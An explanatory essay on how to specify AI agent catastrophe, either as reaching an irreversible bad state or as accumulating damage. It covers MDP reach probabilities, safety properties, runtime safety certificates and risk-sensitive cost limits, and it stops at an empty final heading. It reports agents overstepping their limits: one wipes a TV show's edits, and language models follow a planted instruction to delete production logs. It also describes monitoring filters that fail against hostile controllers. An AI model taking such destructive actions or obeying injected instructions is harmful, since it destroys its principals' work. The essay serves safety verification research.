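# AI catastrophe as an irreversible state or as accumulating damage

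## How a catastrophe is specified for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages, and spending money. Some of these actions can do great harm. To show that an agent is safe, whether by proof or by measurement, people need an exact statement of the harm they want to exclude. They can specify a bad state that the agent must never bring about, or they can count damage as it accumulates and require the total to stay low.

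An organisation that hands much of its daily work to an AI agent could fail in one afternoon if the agent deletes its records and there is no other copy. It could also fail if the agent wastes a little money every day, on repeated queries and servers nobody switched off, until after some years the organisation cannot pay its bills.

Milder versions of both kinds of catastrophe have reached the news. Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, months of work, so the show could not air. As an example of accumulating damage, *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) tells of a chief executive whose agent used $1,000 of tokens (the units of text by which providers bill for a language model) in a weekend. The executive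 called this "not that much", which is fair for one weekend, but the same spending every weekend would come to $52,000 a year. In a survey covered by *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026), 21% of enterprises had no way to stop runaway agent spending in real time.

Suppose the organisation appoints a checker, either a person or a program, to watch for catastrophe. In the case of the records, the checker can look for the deletion. In the case of the waste, each day's log shows a loss that a sensible manager would accept, so a checker told to raise the alarm at a catastrophic action would read every log up to the bankruptcy without raising it. The checker's instructions must therefore set a limit on total losses and a period over which to add them up.

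### States, actions and runs

Stating an agent's orders exactly enough for a proof requires a model of the agent at work. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP). Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) define MDPs in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for Storm, which is a program that computes probabilities in such models. An MDP has a set of actions and a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment. One of the states is the start. For each state and each action available in it, the MDP gives the probability of every possible next state.

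The modeller chooses how much to include in a state. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the state is the agent's whole interaction history, and the actions are pieces of text such as replies, code edits and tool calls (requests to outside software). This leaves nothing out, but states hardly ever repeat, so listing them or estimating probabilities for each is infeasible. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) use a far smaller state. They describe an agent in a small file system by four yes-or-no facts, which allow 16 combinations: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it may write, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive command.

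A description this short is valid only if it keeps everything about the past that affects what happens next, which is what "Markov" in the name means. Baheri and Wei checked their description against logs by testing whether the next state still depended on the previous one once the current state and action were known. They found no sign that it did. When they deleted the fact about confirmation, the dependence appeared in four of the seven combinations of state and action that had enough data to test. Passing this test proves little, as Baheri and Wei acknowledge, because the next state may still depend on states before the previous one.

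The MDP describes what each action may lead to, and the policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A policy is memoryless if it depends only on the present state, and has memory if it also depends on what happened earlier. Either kind may choose actions at random. A language model that rereads its transcript before each tool call is a policy with memory.

A run is one sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Once the policy is fixed, every step has a definite probability, and the probability of a run is the product of its steps, as in the formal definition that Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, use. With s for states, a for actions, π for the policy and P for the probabilities in the MDP:

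Pr(run) = π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Suppose the agent has a 0.9 probability of deciding to make a backup, and the backup works with probability 0.8. It then has a 0.5 probability of deciding to delete the old files, and deletion always works. The run in which all of this happens has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.36. The probability of a kind of outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the runs that have it.

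So the probability of a catastrophe in an MDP is defined only for a given policy, or as the worst case over all policies. Volk and colleagues show how much the choice of policy can matter with a children's game in which the players try to pick fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With the same dice and rules, the players pick all the cherries in time with probability 0.77 under the policy that is best for winning and 0.91 under the policy that is best for picking cherries.

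The horizon is the number of steps over which a run is judged. In Baheri and Wei's file system it is ten executed tool calls, not counting calls that their safety filter blocks. How steps are counted matters because a small chance of disaster at each step accumulates over a longer run. A requirement on single decisions cannot replace a requirement on the whole run. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which a safety filter enforces its threshold at every decision. However close to certainty that threshold is set, the probability of avoiding the bad state over the whole run can be arbitrarily small.

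Agents often see only part of the state, and so do the people who check them. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the policy can use only what the agent has observed, and a checker with the same limited view must reason about which states the system might be in. Volk and colleagues point out that verification is then undecidable in general, so no algorithm can decide every case.

### What a specification adds

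A specification states exactly which runs, or which probabilities over runs, count as acceptable. The kind Baheri and Wei use suits the lost records. They mark certain states as unsafe, assume that no later action can leave them, and require the probability of entering one within the horizon (the reach probability) to stay below a chosen ceiling. Haase and Kiefer attach a cost to each step and ask whether the total stays within a budget with a probability of at least, for instance, 0.85. Their kind suits the daily waste if accumulated damage replaces total cost.

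There is another approach, which judges an agent by its expected value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that most theory compares an agent with the best possible one, so that it cannot separate the merely suboptimal from the catastrophic. They compare it with two other things. The baseline value V∅ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent at all. The orthogonal value V⊥ is what they would get from a course of events with no relation to their wishes; in the building game Minecraft, that might be a world of random blocks where a city would have stood. An agent's performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

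V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅

A catastrophe occurs when the agent has moved the world at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline to a world indifferent to us. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of that distance, which seems right.

For the lost records, however, the averaging is a problem. In Marklund and colleagues' toy world, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. If an agent there leaves matters at the baseline in 99 runs out of 100 and reduces them to the orthogonal value in the other, its expected value is about 7.72. Under the definition, it is catastrophic only to degree 0.01, even though one run in a hundred ends in ruin. The definition does offer a scale, though. Someone deciding how much accumulated damage is too much could reasonably ask what share of people's past work it would undo.

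Marklund and colleagues also point out that designers of any kind of specification may be unsure what it should say, even when they know all the relevant facts, because they have not yet taken the time to write it out. Having a language model write it carries its own risk. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated plain-language planning tasks into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were well formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, but a verifier does not detect when a well-formed specification has the wrong meaning, so its approval is worthless in those cases.

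A specification can also be correct but incomplete. Baheri and Wei note that a filter that permits only halting meets any limit on risk. An organisation that also wants its work done has to include that in the specification.

### A proof about the model and a test of the agent

Verification, in the strict sense, establishes something about a mathematical model, while testing means running the agent itself and observing what it does. The two are easy to confuse when the agent is a language model, because the mathematical model can include the actual language model as a component.

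Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, checked language models in this way on MDPs that included a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes in it. Their tool describes a state to the language model in words, reads an action from the reply, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats until no new states appear. Storm then computes the probability of ever falling into the water. For four of the five small open models, this probability was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error). For the fifth model the probability was 0, but its policy could reach only four states, too few to cross the grid. Like the always-halting filter, it avoided catastrophe without being able to complete the task.

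These probabilities are exact, with no sampling error, but they apply only to a language model with a fixed random seed and no memory of earlier steps, on ice whose slipperiness Gross and colleagues specified themselves. The same model with access to its transcript is a different policy, which the calculation does not cover.

Tests do not depend on the MDP being right, but they can easily miss a rare catastrophe. Baheri and Wei put their filter in front of seven controllers, six of them language models, and ran each for 150 episodes, some with a planted instruction to delete the production logs. None of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. This is evidence about how real language models behave, but at 95% confidence it shows only that the average rate of harm is below 0.29%, and below 2% for any single controller.

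One can try to combine the advantages of both by estimating the model from records of real behaviour. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain, which is an MDP with the choice of actions already fixed, from an agent's observed runs. It guarantees, with high confidence, that the learned probabilities are within a set margin of the true ones. The chain describes the agent and its surroundings together, so a new agent needs a new chain. Baheri and Wei estimate only how the surroundings respond to each action, so their bound covers every policy that complies with the filter. The organisation can therefore replace its language model without starting over, provided the surroundings and the definition of harm stay the same.

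Logs of good behaviour are an unreliable source, however, because catastrophes are the events one should expect to be missing from them. Baheri and Wei collected 4,000 episodes from a competent agent that never went near the dangerous sequences of actions. A filter that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities gave those sequences probability zero and certified zero risk. A hostile controller acting through that filter then did harm every time. Baheri and Wei's method assumes that an action missing from the logs could have any outcome, and blocks it wherever it might lead to harm.

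### An example with both harms

A small invented model can represent both of the organisation's troubles. It has 20 states, slightly more than the 16 combinations in Baheri and Wei's file system, and a run lasts 1,000 steps, each of which can be thought of as a single tool call. A run of this length is realistic for a busy agent but much longer than the 5 to 30 actions that Dantas and colleagues give as the reach of existing verified systems. At each step, the agent has a 0.01% chance of committing an unrecoverable act, such as wiping the only copy of the records, and a separate 10% chance of losing one unit of the organisation's resources. The damage limit is 120 units, and a run that loses exactly 120 is still acceptable.

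The policy is fixed, both chances are the same at every step, and what happens at one step doesn't affect the next. These assumptions keep the arithmetic simple enough to follow by hand, but real agents are less regular. An agent that has just lost money in a faulty loop will probably lose more at the next step, and an agent that can delete records may have the opportunity only twice in a run.

A checker of this model has to watch for the unrecoverable act and for accumulated losses. A state can record whether the act has occurred, but none of the 20 states records how much has been lost, so a run that has lost five units and a run that has lost 119 may be in the same state. A modeller could add a running total to the description, and "more than 120 units lost" would then be a state like any other. The form of a specification is therefore partly a choice. This leaves open which harms fit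 which form, how much computation it takes to change a harm from one form to the other, and what the new description leaves out.

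## Catastrophe as a bad state that is reached

A bad state is one that counts as a catastrophe if it is ever reached, such as one in which the only copy of the records has been lost. A run that enters a bad state even once has failed, however useful the agent was before or afterwards. In the running example, which has 20 states, the bad states are the ones in which the unrecoverable act has happened.

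A state is absorbing if no later action can leave it. Making bad states absorbing is convenient because the chance of being in one at the end of a run then equals the chance of ever having entered one. Some harmful states can be left, as when an agent opens a confidential file and then closes it. A modeller can still treat such a harm as absorbing by adding a yes-or-no variable that switches to "yes" when the harm occurs and never switches back, as Baheri and Wei do with their record of destructive commands. So an absorbing state in a model is not evidence that the harm is irreversible in the world. That depends on who could repair the harm and how soon.

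With B for the set of bad states and T for the horizon, the formula for the reach probability is:

reach probability = Pr(sₜ is in B for some t ≤ T)

### Working backwards from the bad state

A checker who does not know the agent's policy needs to find the worst case over every policy that uses only permitted actions. There are too many policies to try one by one. Baheri and Wei's file system has 16 states and six actions, which gives nearly three trillion ways to assign an action to each state, not counting policies with memory.

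A backward recursion gives the answer without listing any policies. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of entering a bad state within k more steps, starting from state s. With no steps left, this is 1 in a bad state and 0 everywhere else. For larger k, bad states keep the value 1, and every other state gets

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The sum is the risk of taking action a now and behaving as dangerously as possible afterwards, and the maximum picks the most dangerous action. After T rounds, the value at the start state is the worst-case reach probability.

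A graph with four states is enough to illustrate the calculation. The agent starts in the Normal state, where it can work, halt, or order a purge of old files. The purge would also wipe the records by mistake. Once ordered, it runs at the next step, and nobody can cancel it.

| State | Work leads to | Halt leads to | Ordering the purge leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Stopped | Purge pending |
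| Purge pending | Records gone | Records gone | Records gone |

Stopped and Records gone are absorbing, and only Records gone is bad. With no steps left, only Records gone has value 1. With one step left, Purge pending also has value 1, because every action there leads to Records gone, while Normal still has value 0. With two steps left, Normal also has value 1, because the worst policy orders the purge and waits.

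Baheri and Wei prove that no policy can exceed these values, even one that remembers the whole transcript or chooses at random. A policy that randomises gets an average of the risks of its actions, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Memory cannot raise the risk either, because the next state depends only on the present state and action. The worst policy may need to know how many steps remain. It does here, because a purge ordered at the last step comes too late to do harm within the horizon. With an unlimited horizon, the policy does not need this information, because one without memory or randomness can attain the maximum, according to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

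The recursion takes little compute when the model is small. In the running example, with 20 states and a fixed policy, each step takes at most 400 multiplications, so 1,000 steps take at most 400,000. A laptop can do that in well under a second.

With an unlimited horizon, there is no last round from which to start the recursion. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, computes the exact answer in polynomial time. In practice, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports, it often performs worse than other methods beyond a few thousand states. Model checkers such as Storm instead repeat the recursion until the values settle. Until about 2014, they had no sound rule for when to stop, and the values they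 reported were only lower bounds. A program that stopped too early would therefore underestimate the probability of catastrophe, which is a worse error than overestimating it. Newer versions of the method also compute an upper bound.

### The point of no return

In Purge pending, the records still exist, so the state is not bad, but no policy can save them. It is therefore a point of no return, meaning a state that is not yet bad but from which every policy leads to a bad one. Replacing the maximum in the recursion with a minimum gives the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. A state is a point of no return if this lowest risk is 1 and the state is not itself bad.

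A checker that blocks only actions that could lead directly into a bad state will permit the order to purge, since the order leads only to Purge pending. One step later, every action, including halting, could lead directly into a bad state, and blocking them will achieve nothing. The checker has to forbid the order while the agent is still in Normal. With that one action forbidden, Normal has the value 0 for any number of steps.

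The horizon can end after a point of no return but before the bad state is reached. If the agent orders the purge with its last action, the run ends in Purge pending and counts as safe, even though the records disappear a moment later. The modeller can prevent this by also marking Purge pending as bad, or by extending the horizon until every process the agent has started has finished.

Many real situations are less clear-cut. If an administrator notices the purge in time in three cases out of ten, the lowest achievable risk is 0.7, and Purge pending no longer meets the definition of a point of no return. An agent should still avoid that state. It is therefore better for a checker to cap the risk itself than to exclude only points of no return.

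### Safety properties

Computer scientists studied requirements of this kind long before AI agents existed. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In one of his examples, one program puts messages into a buffer of limited size while another takes them out. The safety property is that the first program never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one.

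The two programs can interleave their steps in too many ways to examine each one. Lamport instead looks for an invariant, a statement about the state that is true throughout every run. It is enough to check that the statement is true at the start and that no step can make it false. In the purge example, once the order is forbidden, "the state is Normal or Stopped" passes this check, which proves without using probabilities that the records survive. "The records still exist" fails because it is true in Purge pending and false one step later. So this kind of proof, too, has to exclude the point of no return as well as the bad state.

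The definition of safety that is now usual comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs, the acceptable ones. It is a safety property if every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. In symbols, with σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ, and β for any continuation:

if σ is not in P, then there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ is not in P

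Every violation of a safety property therefore shows in a finite stretch of the run. Alpern and Schneider require the bad thing to be "irremediable" and to happen at an identifiable point. With a liveness property, by contrast, every finite beginning has some acceptable continuation. "The agent eventually finishes the report" is a liveness property, because however long the agent has taken, it might still finish. "The agent finishes the report within 1,000 steps" is a safety property, because a log of 1,000 steps can show that it failed. Alpern and Schneider also show that every property combines a safety part and a liveness part. The always-halting filter meets the safety part of an agent's orders but fails the liveness part.

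Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, explain the same idea with an imaginary "ghost monitor", which watches a run and rejects it as soon as no acceptable continuation is left. In the purge example, it rejects the run on entry to Purge pending, one step before the loss. They contrast this with an average over an infinite run, such as a system's average response time. After any finite number of observations, every average is still possible, so the monitor can never reject a run. If an organisation limited only its average daily waste over an unlimited future, no one could ever tell from a log that the agent had broken the limit.

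Lamport (2024) points out in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that any safety property can be written as an invariant if the modeller adds variables to the state. A running total of losses would be one such variable.

An upper limit on the probability of reaching the bad state differs from a safety property. One run in which the agent deletes the records disproves "the agent never deletes the records", but not "the agent deletes the records with probability below 1%".

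### How small risks combine over a run

The hazard at a step is the chance of catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. To survive a run, the organisation must survive the first step, then the second given that it survived the first, and so on. With hₜ for the hazard at step t:

survival probability = (1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − h_T)

This holds even if the steps are not independent, because each hazard is already conditional on the earlier steps having gone well.

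In the running example, the hazard is 0.0001 at every step. The probability of avoiding the bad state for 1,000 steps is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the probability of reaching it is 9.5%. Over 10,000 steps, the probability of reaching it is 63%. Keeping that probability under 1% over 1,000 steps would require a hazard of about 0.00001, a tenth of the current value.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

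ln(survival probability) = ln(1 − h₁) + … + ln(1 − h_T) ≈ −(h₁ + … + h_T)

The approximation is good when the hazards are small and their sum isn't large. Adding up the example's hazards gives 10% over 1,000 steps, close to the true 9.5%, but 100% over 10,000 steps, when the true probability is 63%. The sum can also serve as a risk budget. Limiting the reach probability to 1% allows hazards that add up to about 0.01. If an agent takes a single gamble of 0.5%, it uses half of this, which leaves a hazard of about 0.000005 for each of the other 999 steps.

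So even under a specification that only names a bad state, something adds up over the run, but it is risk rather than damage. Halfway through a run without a deletion, the records are as complete as they were at the start, but the organisation has probably lost about 50 units of its resources to waste.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give a learning agent the goal of maximising the survival product. At each step the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the survival product is all the payoffs multiplied together. The agent never observes the payoffs, which is realistic because people can see whether a disaster occurred but not how likely it was. The agent's regret is the mentor's survival probability minus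 its own.

Most learning theory requires only that the average error per step shrink towards zero as the horizon grows. Plaut and colleagues consider this far too weak, and require the total regret to go to zero. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a hazard of 1/√T at each of T steps. The hazard is 1% with 10,000 steps and 0.1% with a million, so the average error does shrink towards zero. But the hazards add up to 100 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, and the survival probability is practically zero in both.

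In general, no agent can meet this requirement and also become self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps at which an agent asks for help goes to zero, then in the worst case its regret goes to 1, even though the mentor never causes a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible situations into so many sections that the agent never asks for help in most of them. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help in another. The agent therefore has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up to near-certain catastrophe.

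The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for ordinary learning methods, and that an action which is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. An agent that asks for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar can bring both its regret and its rate of asking toward zero as the number of steps, T, grows. But the bound on regret shrinks slowly, roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) if n numbers describe a situation. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about two million times as many steps. Actual agents may do better than the bound, but an organisation could not rely on the theorem for a run of 1,000 steps.

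### A certificate for tool-using agents

Baheri and Wei apply the backward recursion to agents that act through tools. Their filter lists the permitted actions for each combination of their four yes-or-no facts, and the recursion takes the maximum over those actions only. They don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate them from the frequencies in the logs, with a margin of error that narrows as observations accumulate. In every round, they assume the worst case within that margin by shifting probability towards the most dangerous next state. The result is the certificate, an upper limit that holds with 95% confidence over the logs on the probability that any policy obeying the filter enters an unsafe state.

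They tested the certificate on a seven-by-seven grid with known probabilities and an unsafe block in the middle. Using 12,000 logged episodes of 16 steps, they certified that the risk of entering the block was at most 7.2%. The exact worst case was 0.9%, and a hostile controller playing the worst permitted policy entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes. The certified bound was therefore correct but about eight times the exact worst case, and the filter forbade half of the available moves to achieve it. With ten times as many logs, the bound for the same filter fell to 2.3%.

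In the file system, none of the 1,050 filtered episodes were harmful, whereas without the filter the rate of harmful episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% across the seven controllers. Without the filter, the largest language model, with seven billion parameters, followed the planted instruction in 31 of the 39 episodes that contained it. With the filter, it attempted the deletion in all 39, and the filter blocked every attempt without lowering the model's success rate on its task. A smaller model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because, after a refusal, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

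These are small models by late-2026 standards, but the certificate applies equally to cleverer ones, provided Baheri and Wei's four numbered assumptions hold:

- **Markov state.** The next state depends only on the present facts and the action. If the probabilities can vary with the earlier history by up to η (the sum of the differences over all next states), the bound on risk rises by at most Tη/2. Keeping this surcharge under 1% requires an η of 0.002 over ten calls and 0.00002 over 1,000. In the file system the largest difference in the logs was 0.08, no more than chance would produce, but logs as coarse as these cannot confirm such small values.
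- **Irreversibility.** Unsafe states are absorbing. A failure here does little damage to the proof. If someone can in fact restore the files, the certificate still bounds the chance of the deletion, and merely overstates the lasting harm.
- **Safe stop.** From any state that is not yet unsafe, halting hands control to a person and ends the episode safely. This assumes away every point of no return. In Purge pending, halting the agent does not halt the purge, and a certificate that treats halting as safe would be wrong.
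- **Independence from the controller.** The surroundings respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The assumption fails if the description of an action omits something that matters, such as which folder a deletion applies to. It would also fail if a person who grants confirmations gave them more readily to a more persuasive model, and then a certificate built from one agent's logs would not carry over to its successor.

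The proof also needs, for each action, a complete list of the states that could follow. Listing too many states only loosens the certificate, but omitting a possible one breaks the guarantee, and the proof has no extra term to compensate. For example, an engineer who forgets that a "write" can overwrite the only copy of a file gets a number that looks valid but is meaningless. A more capable agent is more likely to find the route the engineer forgot.

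Even a valid certificate covers only one task. The file-system filter had to keep the risk within 5% per task, but risk compounds over tasks just as it does over steps. If each of 100 tasks carried the full 5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 99.4%.

### What no algorithm can decide

The recursion needs a list of states. Without one, no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it will ever cause a catastrophe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a short proof. For any computer program, we can define an agent that does something catastrophic if the program finishes and otherwise idles. An algorithm that could decide for every agent whether it will ever cause a catastrophe could then also decide for every program whether it finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

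Nayebi responds by limiting the horizon to a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the agent's description, and argues that a randomised algorithm can then check safety quickly. But "safe" here means that the probability of catastrophe within the horizon is exactly zero, and sampling runs cannot establish that, no matter how many end without a catastrophe.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses a model closer to current agents, in which a language model has a computer run programs and adds each result to its context. The question is undecidable here as well. It becomes decidable if the length of the context, the size of the values in it and the running time of each tool are all limited, and if dangerous requests can be recognised. Under these limits the agent has finitely many possible contexts, so it must eventually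 stop or repeat itself, and one can simulate it until it does. Removing any one of the three limits makes the question undecidable again.

A decidable problem can still be infeasible to solve. For a context of only 20 entries, each 0 or 1, a verifier that can only query what the agent would do in a given context may need 1,048,595 queries, and each additional entry roughly doubles that number. Reading the agent's code does not help in the worst case. Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem can be PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems.

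These results are consistent with the recursion being fast, because computer scientists measure speed relative to the size of the input. For an explicit model, the input is the full list of states and probabilities, and the work is modest relative to its size. For an agent, the input is a description, and a short description can generate an enormous list. Twelve yes-or-no facts give 4,096 states, about the size at which linear programming starts to become difficult, and 50 give about a quadrillion. The hardness results also concern the worst case over all agents, so a particular agent built to be easy to check may still be so. The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper is too sweeping in this respect.

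Baheri and Wei avoid the difficulty by restricting the agent to six kinds of action and assuming that it will use them as harmfully as the filter permits, so they don't need to predict its behavior. This works because actions such as reading a file or sending a message have few possible results. But an action such as "run this program" might do anything that the agent's permissions allow, and no filter can determine in general from a program's text what it will do. The possible results would have to include the loss of the records, so the filter would have to block the action or accept a certificate close to 1. Coding agents run programs all the time. A proof that such an agent cannot destroy the records has to be based on where its programs run and what they can access, for example a machine with no write access to the only copy.

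## Catastrophe as damage that adds up

The organisation's daily waste offers no single catastrophic action to block, so a specification has to limit the total. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give each step of a run a loss of zero or more and add these up. With cₜ for the loss at step t and T for the number of steps, the accumulated damage is

D = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}

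In the running example, cₜ is 1 if the organisation loses a unit at that step and 0 if it doesn't. D varies between runs even when the policy is fixed, so the organisation may lose 92 units in one run and 107 in the next. Whoever writes the specification has to choose which feature of D's distribution to limit.

### Ways to limit the total

The most common demand limits the expected total, which is the average over all runs:

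E[D] ≤ d

An MDP with such a limit attached is a constrained MDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity to convenience. Damage then has the same mathematical form as reward, so a learning algorithm can maximise reward minus λ times damage. The multiplier λ is the weight given to each unit of damage, and the algorithm raises it while average damage is above d. Expected totals are also quick to compute, as Piribauer and Baier (2024) note in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, while most alternatives are not.

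A chance constraint limits how often the total may exceed d. With δ for the permitted share of runs,

Pr(D ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

Haase and Kiefer's requirement of staying within a budget with probability 0.85 has this form, with δ = 0.15.

A quantile turns the question round. The modeller fixes a probability p and asks for the limit:

p-quantile of D = the smallest r for which Pr(D ≤ r) ≥ p

*Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) gives the example of a computing platform whose operators want the smallest energy budget that leaves a better than 98% chance of finishing every task, even in the worst case. The organisation could ask the same question about the size of its reserve.

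Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average damage over the worst fraction α of runs. If q(u) is the u-quantile of D, then

CVaR_α(D) = (1/α) · ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Tetteh and Fleming estimate it for α = 0.1 by running a policy 100 times and averaging the ten most costly runs.

Some limits allow no exceptions. Under an anytime constraint, as McMahan and Zhu (2024) define it in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the running total must stay within the limit at every moment, with probability 1:

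Pr(c₀ + … + cₜ ≤ d for every t < T) = 1

Their reason is that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". The policy in the running example breaks any such limit below 1,000 units, because it could lose a unit at every step, though this is extremely unlikely.

An agent under a strict limit on total damage also needs to remember how much damage has occurred so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that can go left, which earns reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. If the limit is Δ units, the best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A memoryless policy that ever goes left could do so more than Δ times, so the only safe memoryless policy goes right at once and earns the least.

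Finally, one can limit the average loss per step over an endless run:

lim (N → ∞) (1/N) · E[c₀ + … + c_{N−1}] ≤ b

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) recommends this measure for continuing tasks because it doesn't require choosing an end point. It protects poorly against bankruptcy, however. With b = 0.1, the organisation may lose 100 units in 1,000 steps, 1,000 units in 10,000, and so on indefinitely. A single loss of any size also has no effect on the long-run average. The measure suits an organisation whose income replaces its losses about as fast as they occur.

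### When the measures disagree

Suppose policy A loses 100 units in every run, while policy B loses nothing in 99% of runs and 10,000 units in the remaining 1%. The table compares them with the policy in the running example.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of losing more than 120 | 0 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 99% quantile | 100 | 0 | 123 |
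| CVaR, worst 1% of runs | 100 | 10,000 | 126 |
| Largest possible total | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A limit on the expected total gives the same result for all three policies. B looks safest by the 99% quantile, because 99% of its runs lose nothing, but by far the worst by CVaR. A chance constraint with δ = 1% depends only on how often a policy exceeds the limit, not by how much, so it accepts B and rejects the running example, even though the running example's bad runs mostly exceed the limit by a few units.

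Which of these measures is right depends on the organisation. An organisation with 120 units in reserve and no other income should choose A, because B would ruin it in one run out of a hundred. A large firm that can absorb a loss of 10,000 and runs the agent thousands of times a year will lose about the same amount with A as with B, so the expected total is a sensible measure for it.

The 1.7% comes from the binomial distribution, since each of the 1,000 steps independently has a 10% chance of a loss:

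Pr(D > 120) = Σ C(1000, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9^(1000−k), for k from 121 to 1,000, ≈ 0.0173

Here C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k steps have a loss. The average number of losses is 100 and the standard deviation is √(1000 · 0.1 · 0.9), or about 9.5, so the limit is roughly two standard deviations above the average. In this example, the probability of reaching the unrecoverable act is 9.5%, more than five times the probability of breaching the damage limit.

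That comparison depends a lot on the horizon. If the run lasts 1,200 steps instead of 1,000, the reach probability rises only to 11.3%, but the average damage is 120 and the chance of passing the limit rises to about 48%. A checker who sees few breaches in many 1,000-step runs therefore learns almost nothing about slightly longer ones.

The 1.7% figure also depends on the losses being independent. Suppose the agent instead has a 1% chance at each step of entering a faulty loop that wastes ten units at once. The expected total is still 100, but the chance of passing 120 is now 21%, twelve times as high. A modeller who knows only the average rate of loss should not trust the 1.7%.

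Tetteh and Fleming measured how far apart the average and the tail can be in practice by testing five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, in which a simulated robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The budget was 25 units of cost over a run of up to 1,000 steps. In the worst tenth of runs, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. This is weaker evidence against expected-cost limits than it seems, because in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task the policy also exceeded the budget on average. The remaining combination met the budget on average, with a cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It also earned only about a ninth of the reward that the best algorithms earned on the same task.

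Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter constraints, including some aimed at the tail. On the task they studied most closely, the reward fell towards zero as the penalties grew, while the worst tenth of runs still averaged more than about 130. But in simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the tail within budget and kept the reward. They tentatively suggest that an agent can meet a tail limit when it can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. If it can't, an organisation that insists on the limit may have to give up the task.

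An expected total also averages over the situations in which the agent works. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet a limit on this total while often breaking a rule in a hard scenario, if it never breaks the rule in easy ones. If the permitted rate of violations is 5% and hard cases make up 5% of the work, the policy can break the rule in every hard case and still meet the limit. The paper's remedy is a separate limit for each scenario, which requires someone to list the scenarios first.

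### The sum and the maximum

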